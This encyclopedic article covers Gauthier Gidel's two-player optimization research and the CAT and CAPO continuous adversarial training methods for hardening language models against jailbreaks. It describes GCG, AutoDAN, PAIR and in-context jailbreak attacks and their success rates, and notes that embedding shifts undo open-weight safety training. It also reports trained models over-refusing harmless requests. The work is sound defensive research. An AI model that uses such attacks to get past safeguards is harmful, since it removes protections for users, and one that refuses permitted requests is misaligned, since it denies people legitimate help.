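# Gauthier Gidel's research on the adversarial robustness of language models

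## Gidel's posts and research on two-player optimization

Gauthier Gidel is a computer scientist at Université de Montréal who works on game theory, optimization and machine learning. Much of his research concerns problems in which two players adjust their choices against each other, and since 2024 he and his co-authors have applied this two-player framing to the safety of large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and that people then use to answer requests. Developers train it further to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

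Gidel and his co-authors' 2024 work on jailbreaks introduced two training methods, CAT and CAPO. Both are forms of adversarial training, in which a program alters the training inputs to make the model fail and the model learns from the altered versions. The methods build on a difference between changing text and changing the model's internal representation of it. Software cuts text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone who attacks through the text has to swap one token for another from a fixed vocabulary, whereas embeddings can be changed by any amount, including to values that match no token.

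### Posts and funding

Gauthier Gidel is an assistant professor in the university's Department of Computer Science and Operations Research (DIRO) and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, according to his Mila profile. He did his doctorate under Simon Lacoste-Julien, and his website lists internships at Sierra, Element AI and DeepMind during that time.

Gidel has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) since 2020 (CIFAR, *Gauthier Gidel*). The institute renewed the chair in October 2025 with five years of dedicated funding, and Brooks (2025) published short interviews with the chairholders in *Advancing AI research in Canada*. Asked how the money had helped his research, Gidel said it had let him hire a postdoctoral researcher, Quentin Bertrand, early in his career. He said they "have been pioneering the theory of iterative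 retraining", which studies generative models trained on their own synthetic data. About the renewal, he said that his group now had momentum and that he wanted to go "full speed" on his research vision, but he didn't mention jailbreaks in either answer.

The web contains more and more model output, so later models will train on a mixture of human and synthetic data, and errors could compound from one generation to the next. According to the abstract that Mila lists, Gidel and his co-authors prove that repeated retraining stays stable if the first model approximates the real data well enough and the mixture contains a large enough share of real data. They checked the theory by retraining image generators on two standard image datasets.

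Gidel's robustness research has its own, smaller funding. In June 2025 CIFAR gave him one of ten AI Safety Catalyst Grants, worth $100,000 for one year, for a project called "Adversarial robustness of LLM safety". Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, describes a project mostly about attacks. Gidel proposed an automated and more efficient way of finding weaknesses in LLMs, with methods borrowed from attacks on image models, which developers could then use in evaluation and training. He also takes part in two projects at IVADO, a Montreal research consortium. IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI* lists him and Aaron Courville for work on evaluating biases in LLMs, and both of them with Chris Pal and Siva Reddy for work on the vulnerabilities of web agents, which are LLMs that act on websites. In April 2025 he spoke on adversarial training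 at a workshop in Berkeley, which IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) summarizes. LawZero, the non-profit AI safety organization that Yoshua Bengio founded, also lists him on its site, but its page *Gauthier Gidel* gives only his university posts and a biography, with no role at LawZero.

Jailbreak robustness is one of Gidel's several lines of research and, judging by his recent papers, probably not the largest. Mila's list of his papers includes work on fast image generators, planning in reinforcement learning, and a game-theoretic model of why AI companies release or withhold their models. The two-player problem connects much of this work, including the research on robustness.

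### Training against an attacker

Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which dealt with image classifiers. Write θ for the weights of the model, z for an input, c for the correct answer to it, and δ for an alteration of the input whose size may not exceed a limit ε. The problem is then:

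```
min over θ of the average over (z, c) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, z + δ, c) ]
```

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. An attacker picks δ to raise it, and the trainer picks θ to lower it. Mathematicians call this a min-max problem, or a saddle-point problem, after the shape of the surface near a solution. The attacker moves second and knows the weights, so a low value of the whole expression means that no alteration within the limit does much damage, on average over the data.

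Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a neural network. The usual approach is to take several small steps on δ, each along the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and then one step on θ to lower the loss under the resulting alteration. With ten attack steps for each step on the weights, training needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

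The limit ε only makes sense if a change can be small. A pixel in an image can become slightly brighter, but tokens are discrete, so the formulation does not carry over directly to text. Embeddings are attractive because they can be changed slightly.

### The game min over x, max over y of xy

Apart from the computation they require, min-max problems are hard to optimize because each player's step changes the problem the other is solving. A small enough step downhill therefore doesn't guarantee progress, as it does in ordinary training, where there is only one quantity to lower.

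Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied this in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where it troubled people most at the time. A GAN is a pair of neural networks, one that makes images and one that tries to tell them from real ones, and training the pair was notoriously unstable. To show why, they used a game in which one player chooses a number x to make the product xy small and the other chooses a number y to make it large. The solution is x = 0, y = 0, where neither player gains by changing only their own number.

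Both players can follow their gradients at the same time with step size η. The gradient of xy is y with respect to x and x with respect to y. An alternative is the extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976. It first computes where the players would land, then takes the real step from the original point using the gradients at the landing point.

```
Simultaneous gradient steps:
    x_new = x − η·y             y_new = y + η·x

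Extragradient:
    x_look = x − η·y            y_look = y + η·x
    x_new  = x − η·y_look       y_new  = y + η·x_look
```

With η = 0.1 and a starting point of x = 1, y = 0, the simultaneous step lands on (1, 0.1), and the squared distance from the solution increases from 1 to 1.01. Extragradient computes the same point, but only as a lookahead. Its actual update lands on (0.99, 0.1), where the squared distance is 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.

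The same thing happens from every starting point. A simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η², and an extragradient step multiplies it by 1 − η² + η⁴. After 100 steps with η = 0.1, the simultaneous players are at about 1.64 times their starting distance, and the extragradient players are at about 0.61 times theirs. A smaller step size only slows the simultaneous players' movement away from the solution, because 1 + η² is above 1 for every nonzero η.

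Geometrically, the two players' combined direction at any point is at a right angle to the line from that point to the solution. A step in that direction is tangent to a circle around the solution, so it always ends slightly outside the circle. The lookahead uses the direction from a point slightly further round, where it has turned inward enough to overcome the outward drift.

Gidel and colleagues also went through cheaper remedies. If the players take turns, so that y responds to the x that has just moved, the pair neither escapes nor arrives, and circles at a roughly constant distance. The average of all the points visited does then converge to the solution. Averaging does nothing for simultaneous steps, whose average diverges as well. Extragradient's own drawback is that it computes two gradients for every step it takes, and the paper proposes a variant that reuses the previous lookahead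 gradient and so needs only one. (Researchers in online learning had found the same update earlier, as the paper acknowledges.)

### What the convergence theorems cover

The theorems in the paper cover games between the two-number toy game, which proves little about neural networks, and neural network training itself. The two players' directions form one function F, which for the toy game is F(x, y) = (y, −x). The theorems assume that F is monotone, meaning that the product (F(p) − F(q))·(p − q) is never negative for any two points p and q. Monotonicity plays roughly the same role in games as convexity does in ordinary minimization. The toy game barely meets this condition, since the product is zero for every pair of points.

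In practice, gradients are noisy because a program estimates them from small samples of the data. For noisy gradients, the 2018 paper gives a bound from Juditsky and colleagues on the error of extragradient with averaging, where the error is the amount the players could still gain by deviating. The bound assumes that F is monotone, that its output changes at most L times as fast as its input, that the region is bounded with diameter R, that the gradient noise has variance at most σ², and that the step size η is at most 1/(√3·L). After T steps, the average of the lookahead points then has an expected error of at most R²/(ηT) + 7ησ²/2. More steps shrink the first term, but only a smaller step size shrinks the second. Gidel and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for their one-gradient variant, with 13 in place of 7.

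GANs do not satisfy the assumption. The paper acknowledges that F is in general not monotone when the players are neural networks, and it gives no convergence proof for the version of the method used in the experiments, which was built on the popular optimizer Adam. The case for extragradient in GANs therefore rests on the experiments. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the larger of the two network designs reached an inception score (an automatic measure of the quality and variety of generated images) of 8.47 with the lookahead step and averaging. Adam with averaging but no lookahead scored 7.68 when the networks were updated simultaneously and 8.01 when they were updated alternately. The best earlier result cited in the paper was 8.2. Without averaging, the lookahead version scored 7.90, so much of the gain came from averaging. The one-gradient variant, which looks efficient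 in theory, scored 8.01 with averaging, no better than Adam with averaging and alternating updates.

A gap in the theory remained for extragradient itself, even with a monotone F. The known guarantees concerned either the average of all the points visited or the best of them, and what one usually has at the end of a run is the last point. Golowich and colleagues had proved a rate for the last point in 2020, but only under an extra smoothness assumption on the derivatives of F. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021), in *Extragradient Method*, removed that assumption. If F is monotone, its output changes at most L times as fast as its input, and the step size γ is at most 1/(√2·L), then after K steps

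```
‖F(last point)‖² ≤ D² / ( γ² · (1 − L²γ²) · (K + 1) )
```

where D is the distance from the start to a solution. F is zero at a solution, so its size measures how far there is to go, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K. In the toy game L is 1 and the size of F equals the distance from the solution. With the largest step size allowed, the theorem promises that after 100 steps the squared distance is at most 4/101, or about 4%, of what it was. The true figure is under a trillionth, because each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.75. The bound is so much looser because it has to hold for the worst monotone problem there is, and the toy game is a kind one.

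Gorbunov and colleagues found the proof partly by computer. They posed the search for the worst possible F as an optimization problem that software can solve, used the numerical solutions to identify which inequalities mattered, and combined those by hand. This showed that the size of F never grows from one extragradient step to the next, which is the key fact in the proof. Extragradient approximates an older, impractical method that uses the gradient at the point where the step will land. That method has a short convergence proof, but they showed that the short proof doesn't carry over to extragradient by constructing a monotone F for which the property it relies on fails. Modified methods reach a faster rate than the one they proved, 1/K², on monotone problems in general.

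Gorbunov and colleagues list adversarial training among the applications of saddle-point problems, but their theorem does not cover it. The loss of a deep network is not convex in the weights, so F is not monotone. The theorem also applies only to problems without constraints, where the size of F is a valid measure of progress, while adversarial training limits the size of the attack. CAT and CAPO take the min-max formulation from this line of research, along with the lesson that a method that works for one player can fail for two, but they do not use extragradient.

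### Adversarial examples before language models

Two of Gidel's papers from before his LLM work deal directly with robustness. Both concern adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

*Adversarial Example Games*, which Joey Bose, Gidel, Hugo Berard and four others presented at NeurIPS in 2020, studies how well an attacker can do without access to the target model, knowing only what kind of model it is and having similar data. As in adversarial training, a classifier learns to withstand alterations generated by another network, but here the generator is kept at the end instead of the classifier. The paper shows that at the game's equilibrium, the generator can fool any classifier of the given kind.

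The other paper, *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (NeurIPS 2021), is by Sébastien Bubeck, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri, Gidel and Rémi Tachet des Combes. It proves that in an untrained network with random weights, one step along the gradient is very likely to flip the sign of the output. The step can be small relative to the input because the input has many dimensions. In the paper's scaling, an input with 10,000 coordinates has length 100, while the output and its gradient both have a size of around one, so a shift of a few units is enough to change the answer. This suggests that bad data and careless training are not the only causes of adversarial examples, though a network with random weights is very different from a trained one.

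Attacks on language models had a different target, the model's refusals. *In-Context Learning Can Re-learn Forbidden Tasks*, also on Mila's list, tested whether examples in a prompt could get a model to do tasks it had been trained to refuse. On the safety task, the attack worked without any adaptation on two small open models, Starling-7B and Vicuna-7B, but it failed on Llama2-7B.

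## How continuous adversarial training works

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) examines whether training a model against shifted embeddings also protects it against text attacks. The paper appeared online in May 2024 and at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year. Gidel is the fourth of five authors, after Sophie Xhonneux of Mila, Alessandro Sordoni and Stephan Günnemann, and before Leo Schwinn of the Technical University of Munich.

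It wasn't obvious that this training would protect against text attacks. A slightly shifted embedding usually matches no token, and no shift, however large, makes a prompt longer, so text attacks mostly lie outside the set of shifts that the model trains against. There were still reasons to try it. Schwinn, Gidel and others had already found that shifted embeddings can undo the safety training of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Adversarial training on embeddings had also worked for older language models such as BERT, and it was expected to take far less computation than training on text attacks.

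### Why searching over text is expensive

If an attacker can add 20 tokens to a request and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible additions. A gradient can help identify promising tokens, but tokens are discrete, so a program can't adjust them in small steps along the gradient. It has to test whole candidates, and each test requires running the model.

The best-known search of this kind is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, fresh attacks on 32 requests would take more than ten hours, and the model would need new ones after its next update.

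HarmBench is mainly a collection of harmful requests, with a classifier that detects harmful answers. Mazeika and colleagues also used it to develop R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which makes training on GCG attacks practical by never running a full search. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. Before each update of the weights, it draws some of them, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains the model on the results. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Even so, each of the five steps must score 512 candidates per prompt.

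### One step of CAT

CAT keeps most of R2D2's training objective and replaces the text search with a continuous attack. It trains on harmful requests from HarmBench's training data, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that".

The attack comes first. The program converts the request into embeddings and computes how the log-probability of the harmful answer changes as they change. It then moves every coordinate of every embedding by a fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and repeats this ten times. The shift of each token has to stay inside a ball of radius ε:

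```
Repeat 10 times:
    δ ← δ + α · sign( gradient of log p(harmful answer | request + δ) )
    with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every token i
```

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. It is 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, so an embedding can move by about a twentieth of a typical embedding's length, and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion), the main text gives 0.1, but the appendix lists 0.3 for CAT.

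With the shift fixed, the program updates the model to lower a loss with three terms:

```
loss =  − 0.5 · log p(refusal | request + δ)            toward
        + 0.5 · log p(harmful answer | request + δ)     away
        − 1.0 · log p(good answer | ordinary request)   utility
```

The toward term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the away term makes the harmful answer less likely. A model could satisfy both terms by refusing everything, so the utility term also trains it on ordinary conversations, with no shift applied. These come from UltraChat200k, a public dataset that R2D2 also uses. There are seven ordinary conversations for each harmful request, so a batch of 64 should contain 56 conversations and 8 attacked requests.

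The away term has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce the loss further by making an already improbable answer even less probable. In preliminary experiments, this term tended to dominate. Models that reduced it too far stopped answering harmless requests, and the toward term caused similar trouble. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off to each term, beyond which further progress counts only a thousandth as much. The away cut-off is −5, a probability of about 0.7%, except for Llama2-7B, where it is −7.5. The toward cut-off is 0.5, a refusal probability of about 61%. The formula in the paper reverses the cut-off by flattening the loss above it, where the model still has something to learn. The appendix instead describes clamping values below the cut-off, which fits the purpose.

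For its away term, R2D2 instead minimizes −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. This loss approaches zero as p does. Its gradient with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.01, whereas the gradient of CAT's away term stays constant until the term reaches its cut-off. When Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version with continuous attacks, they couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful, even though that version seems safer in theory.

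The updates are ordinary fine-tuning. The original weights stay frozen, and the program trains small additional matrices attached to the model's linear layers, a technique called LoRA. It also stores the model at 4-bit precision to save memory.

### CAPO: preference training under attack

CAPO drops the utility data. It adapts a family of methods that train on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model. CAPO treats the refusal as preferred and the harmful answer as rejected, and it shifts the request's embeddings the same way CAT does.

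For the loss, Xhonneux and colleagues chose a variant called identity preference optimization (IPO), from Azar, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Write p for the model in training and p₀ for the original model:

```
h    =  log [ p(refusal | request + δ) / p₀(refusal | request) ]
      − log [ p(harmful answer | request + δ) / p₀(harmful answer | request) ]

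loss =  ( h − 1/(2β) )²
```

The gap h measures how far the model has moved towards refusing from its starting point. With β = 0.25, the value the appendix lists for both models, the target is 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2. (The accompanying text gives 0.5 for Phi-3-Mini, which would make its target 1.) With an unchanged model and no attack, h = 0 and the loss is 4. If the attack then makes the harmful answer e³ (about 20) times likelier without changing the refusal's probability, h = −3 and the loss is 25. To bring the loss to zero, the model must more than cancel the attack, raising the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer to e² (about 7.4) times their original value without an attack.

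The squared loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short. At h = 4 it is again 4, and at h = 20 it is 324. DPO's loss, −log σ(βh), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, instead keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.47 at h = 2 to 0.007 at h = 20. The squared loss thus discourages the model from moving its relative probabilities far from the original ones, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains. In CAPO, this pull towards the original model, which already answers ordinary requests, replaces the utility data.

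This safeguard is weaker than it may sound. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If both start at 10%, the refusal could fall to 1% and the harmful answer to 0.135%. The gap would be exactly on target, but most of their probability would have moved to some third answer. CAPO also trains only on harmful requests, so its loss does not directly address harmless ones, such as a request for a cake recipe. Experiments are needed to check whether the model still answers those.

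The original model always gets the unshifted request. When Xhonneux and colleagues shifted the original model's request too, training with the DPO loss became unstable. They suspect that the original model's probabilities on the unshifted request are roughly the right reference for a safe answer, and that the shift would spoil that reference.

Equation 5 in the paper, which defines CAPO, has a sign error. As written, training would minimize the negative of the squared loss, which would drive h away from its target without limit. DPO needs a minus sign because its log σ(βh) is a quantity to maximize, and the sign was probably left in by mistake when the IPO loss replaced the DPO loss. The published NeurIPS version has the same error. So does *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that gives more weight to the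 requests with the highest loss under attack. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) gives the IPO loss without the minus sign.

### The attacker and the model have different objectives

In the min-max problem of Madry and colleagues, the attacker raises the same loss that the model lowers. In CAT and CAPO, the attacker only tries to make one particular harmful answer more likely, while the model is trained to make that answer less likely, to make the refusal more likely and, in CAT, to handle ordinary conversations. Only the first of these goals, the away term, directly opposes the attack.

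When the attacker and the model share one loss, Danskin's theorem implies, under smoothness assumptions, that the gradient at the attacker's worst alteration is the right direction for lowering the worst-case loss. This justification for the usual training procedure doesn't hold when the two have different objectives, as they do here. The attack also doesn't look for alterations that suppress the refusal without producing the chosen harmful answer. Xhonneux and colleagues mention attacking the refusal, or using two separate attacks, as future work, and note that computing two attacks would require more computation.

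Adversarial training can still work when the two players have different objectives. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* and argued that the standard formulation loses its robustness guarantees in practice because algorithms replace the classification error with a smoother loss. In their alternative, each player optimizes its own objective, and the method reached comparable robustness without the overfitting common in adversarial training. Their game differs from CAT's, so the result shows only that the players' objectives don't have to be strictly opposed.

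CAT and CAPO use ordinary optimizers instead of extragradient. Signed gradient steps choose the shift, and AdamW, a standard optimizer for neural networks, updates the weights. The trouble in the game xy arose because each player took one small step at a time. In CAT and CAPO, the attacker takes ten steps before each weight update, which is closer to solving the inner problem first.

### What the training costs

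Xhonneux and colleagues measure an attack's computation by counting model passes. A forward pass runs the model on one text, and a backward pass computes a gradient. In one round of attack on one prompt, R2D2 takes five search steps, each with 513 forward passes and one backward pass, for a total of 2,570 passes. An attack on the embeddings takes ten steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, for a total of 20 passes, or 128.5 times fewer.

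For a whole training run, they add the passes for the loss itself. An ordinary conversation needs one forward and one backward pass, and a harmful request needs two of each because it has two answers:

```
R2D2:  2,000 updates × [ 2 × (224 + 2·32) + 32 × 2,570 ]  =  165,632,000
CAPO:    360 updates × [ 2 × (2·64)       + 64 × 20    ]  =      552,960
CAT:     780 updates × [ 2 × (54 + 2·8)   +  8 × 20    ]  =      234,000
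```

CAT's line lists 54 ordinary conversations, but a 7:1 mix requires 56, which would raise the total by about 1%. The attacks account for over 99% of R2D2's passes. CAPO needs more passes than CAT because it attacks all 64 requests in a batch, whereas CAT attacks 8.

R2D2 therefore takes about 300 times as many passes as CAPO (the paper's headline figure is 299) and about 708 times as many as CAT. On a single A100 with Mistral-7B, one update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with either CAT or CAPO, though R2D2's batches were four times as large.

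The count for R2D2 may be too high. It assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, a batch size that Xhonneux and colleagues took from the HarmBench code repository. In the HarmBench paper, Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with 8 attacked prompts each. With those settings, the attacks take about 10.3 million passes (500 × 8 × 2,570), which is 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's. Mazeika and colleagues also report 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU hours, whereas 2,000 updates at 1,567.8 seconds each would take 871 GPU hours.

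Passes are an imperfect measure because a GPU can process many candidates at once. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared R2D2 with a related method that shifts both the embeddings and the activations in the model's inner layers. That method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Continuous attacks require much less computation by all of these measures, but the factor could be anywhere from tens to hundreds.

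Using one large attack step instead of ten cuts CAPO's total to 138,240 passes, a quarter of the ten-step figure. In a preliminary test on Gemma, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the one-step version was about as robust to GCG as the ten-step version.

### Why training on shifts could help against text

The 2024 paper tests whether protection carries over from embeddings to text, but it offers no theory of why it should. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied a linear transformer, a much simpler version of the architecture behind LLMs. Its prompt is a list of numerical examples from which it has to predict the value for a new point. The attacker alters the last few examples, which stands in for adding text to the end of a request. Fu and Wang trained this model against embedding shifts of size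 up to ε and proved an upper limit on its error under the prompt attack. The limit falls as ε grows, so training against larger shifts in the embeddings gives a better guarantee against an attack on the prompt.

The guarantee also depends on how unevenly the embedding matrix stretches different directions, and Fu and Wang added a penalty for this unevenness to CAT's loss. Their proof covers linear regression, not refusals, so it suggests how CAT might work in LLMs but doesn't guarantee that it does.

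In *SecPO* (2026), adding continuous attacks to training did not improve defense against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the model is processing for somebody else. The experiments compared DPO on fixed text with six versions that also trained against ten adjustable embeddings. Injections succeeded 1.8% of the time against the model trained only on fixed text, and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time against the others. These attacks inserted extra embeddings, whereas CAT slightly shifts existing ones, so the result doesn't contradict the 2024 paper, but it shows that adding a continuous attack to training doesn't always help. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) trained on text attacks and continuous attacks together in *MixAT*.

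## How well continuous adversarial training stops jailbreaks

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with CAT: Gemma, Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Llama2-7B. They also trained the two smallest, Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, with CAPO. All five date from 2023 or 2024 and have 2 to 7 billion parameters, so by late 2026 the experiments are useful mainly as a test of the idea.

They used the first 40 requests in HarmBench's test set to attack each model before and after training, and HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers. They used three main attacks. GCG adds a string of tokens to the end of the request. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a longer text that surrounds the request. PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request repeatedly, guided by the target's answers.

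The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after training. The last column gives scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers an LLM judge marks out of 10.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Gemma, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 5.76 → 4.58 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 8.14 → 7.39 |
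| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 8.14 → 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 6.74 → 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 7.28 → 5.51 |
| Llama2-7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.27 → 6.04 |

(The paper's own table labels the trained Zephyr as CAPO, but the text and the training settings show that it is CAT.)

GCG and AutoDAN succeeded less often on every model after training, so protection against shifted embeddings carries over to some text attacks. Results were uneven for PAIR, which still worked on 77.5% of requests against Mistral-7B and was just as successful on Phi-3-Mini with CAT as without it. A likely reason is that GCG and AutoDAN add text around the original request, whereas PAIR rewords it. A reworded request can be much further from the training data than one whose embeddings have been shifted slightly.

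The paper describes Phi-3-Mini with CAPO as 100% robust to every attack, but its appendix reports that an in-context attack still worked on 17.5% of requests, down from 85% before adversarial training. This attack fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliance. It never worked on the CAT version. Xhonneux and colleagues judged the answers to this attack by hand because some were so unlike human text that the classifier was unreliable on them. They also tried an adaptive attack, which always worked on Phi-3-Mini without adversarial training but never on either trained version.

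### Forty requests and a noisy attack

With 40 requests, each success adds 2.5 percentage points to an attack's measured success rate. If the true rate is p, the attack fails 40 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^40, which is 5% when p is 7.2%. Zero successes in 40 trials are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. Mistral-7B's drop from 35 GCG successes to 7 is far too large to be chance. The gap between CAT and CAPO on Gemma, 2 successes against 7, could be chance, because two equally robust models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time.

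PAIR's results also vary between runs because the attacking model samples its rewordings at random. Dékány and colleagues ran it three times against the released CAT version of Zephyr and got success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. GCG's success rate stayed between 5% and 7.5% over the same three runs. On a larger set of 240 requests, PAIR succeeded 20.8% of the time, about twice the 10% reported in the 2024 paper.

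The evidence that CAT is more robust than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, rests largely on PAIR, because GCG and AutoDAN never succeeded against R2D2 in the 2024 tests. The paper gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40% in the text and 60% in the table, compared with 10% against CAT. Dékány and colleagues found the reverse in their main comparison, where the rates were 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. CAT clearly needs less computation than R2D2, but it is much less certain that CAT is more robust.

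### Is it the attacks that help?

Fine-tuning a model on refusals might make it more robust even without any attack. To test this, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with CAPO's preference loss but without the shifts. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request in each case. With shifts computed in ten steps, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma, and with shifts computed in one step, it fell by 62.5. The gain therefore comes from the shifts, and one step is enough to produce it. The one-step version lost slightly more on ordinary benchmarks, such as 4.6 points instead of 2.6 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

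The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between how well models resist continuous attacks and how well they resist GCG, with a p-value of 0.0075. It does not state the number of models, but these figures imply four. (With four points, the p-value of a correlation r is 1 − r, so r = 0.9925 gives both figures.) All of them are versions of Gemma trained with CAPO under different settings. This is some evidence that continuous attacks can substitute for GCG when tuning one model, but weak evidence for the broader suggestion that they are a reliable proxy for text attacks.

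Across different values of the shift limit ε, Gemma's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, ranged from about 39% down to zero, and the most robust models scored lowest. According to the main text, larger shifts make the model more robust, but the appendix describes the reverse. The main text is probably right, since it agrees with Fu and Wang's theory.

When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on how far the attack could shift a model's embeddings, it broke every model. They ran this test because some defenses look robust only by making the attacker's gradients useless, and the result showed that the gradients still worked here. It also showed that neither CAT nor CAPO protects an open-weight model against the person running it, since anyone with the weights can shift the embeddings as far as they like.

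### The cost in usefulness

With CAT, Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell from 7.28 to 5.51, slightly below R2D2's 5.74, while its MMLU score fell only from 60.3% to 56.7%. The difference between the two drops is partly due to a flaw that Xhonneux and colleagues found in the usual testing procedure.

Chat models use a format with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Earlier evaluations used this format for harmful requests but left it out for benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC, which measure utility. A model could therefore refuse nearly everything in chat and still seem useful. ARC also gave the model no way to refuse, since it only compares the probabilities of the listed answers.

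To show that some adversarially trained models refuse harmless requests, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 such requests in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story", and sent them in the chat format. R2D2 answered 42.5% of them. Zephyr with CAT answered nearly all, but Phi-3-Mini with CAT answered only 65%. They then asked 5,700 MMLU questions in the chat format. R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. The other CAT and CAPO models each refused at most 20.

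The models had partly learned to refuse requests because of their phrasing. R2D2 refused to tell a story when commanded to but agreed when asked politely, and the same happened with some harmful requests. When the 40 harmful requests were reworded politely, R2D2 complied with 12.5% of them, Mistral-7B with CAT complied with 15%, and Zephyr with CAT complied with none. The classifier missed some harmful answers in this test, so the true rates may be higher.

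Dékány and colleagues later used a harder test of over-refusal, XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that can look dangerous. The original Zephyr complied with 98.8% of them, the CAT version with 50.8% and R2D2 with 33.6%. The same CAT model answered 97.5% of the 2024 paper's harmless requests, so most of its over-refusal did not show up on that small set. Dékány and colleagues also reran the standard benchmarks in the chat format. R2D2's MMLU score fell from 56.1% to 47.8%, while CAT's barely changed, which supports the 2024 diagnosis of R2D2.

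Some models lose much more usefulness than others. Fu and Wang trained six models with their own version of CAT, which used looser cut-offs on the loss, and measured how often an LLM judge preferred each model's answers to those of an older reference model. The rate fell from 91% to 77% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 16% for Mistral-7B. PAIR's success rate against Mistral was also low, at 12.2%, but a model that answers ordinary questions this badly may be unable to give a good harmful answer.

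Fu and Wang's penalty on uneven embedding matrices, which turns CAT into a method they call ER-CAT, is meant to improve this trade-off. It comes from their bound for linear transformers:

```
error  ≤  O( (1 + M·ρ²/N²) · Σ σ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) )  +  O(1)
```

Here N is the number of examples in the prompt, M the number that the attacker alters, ρ the largest alteration, and ε the limit on the embedding shifts in training. The σ_i are the embedding matrix's singular values, its stretching factors. Large ones raise the numerator and a very small σ_min lowers the denominator, so the penalty measures their spread:

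```
ER-CAT loss  =  CAT loss  +  β · Σ (σ_i − average σ)²
```

The bound's last term, O(1), does not shrink as ε grows, so the bound does not guarantee that the error becomes small.

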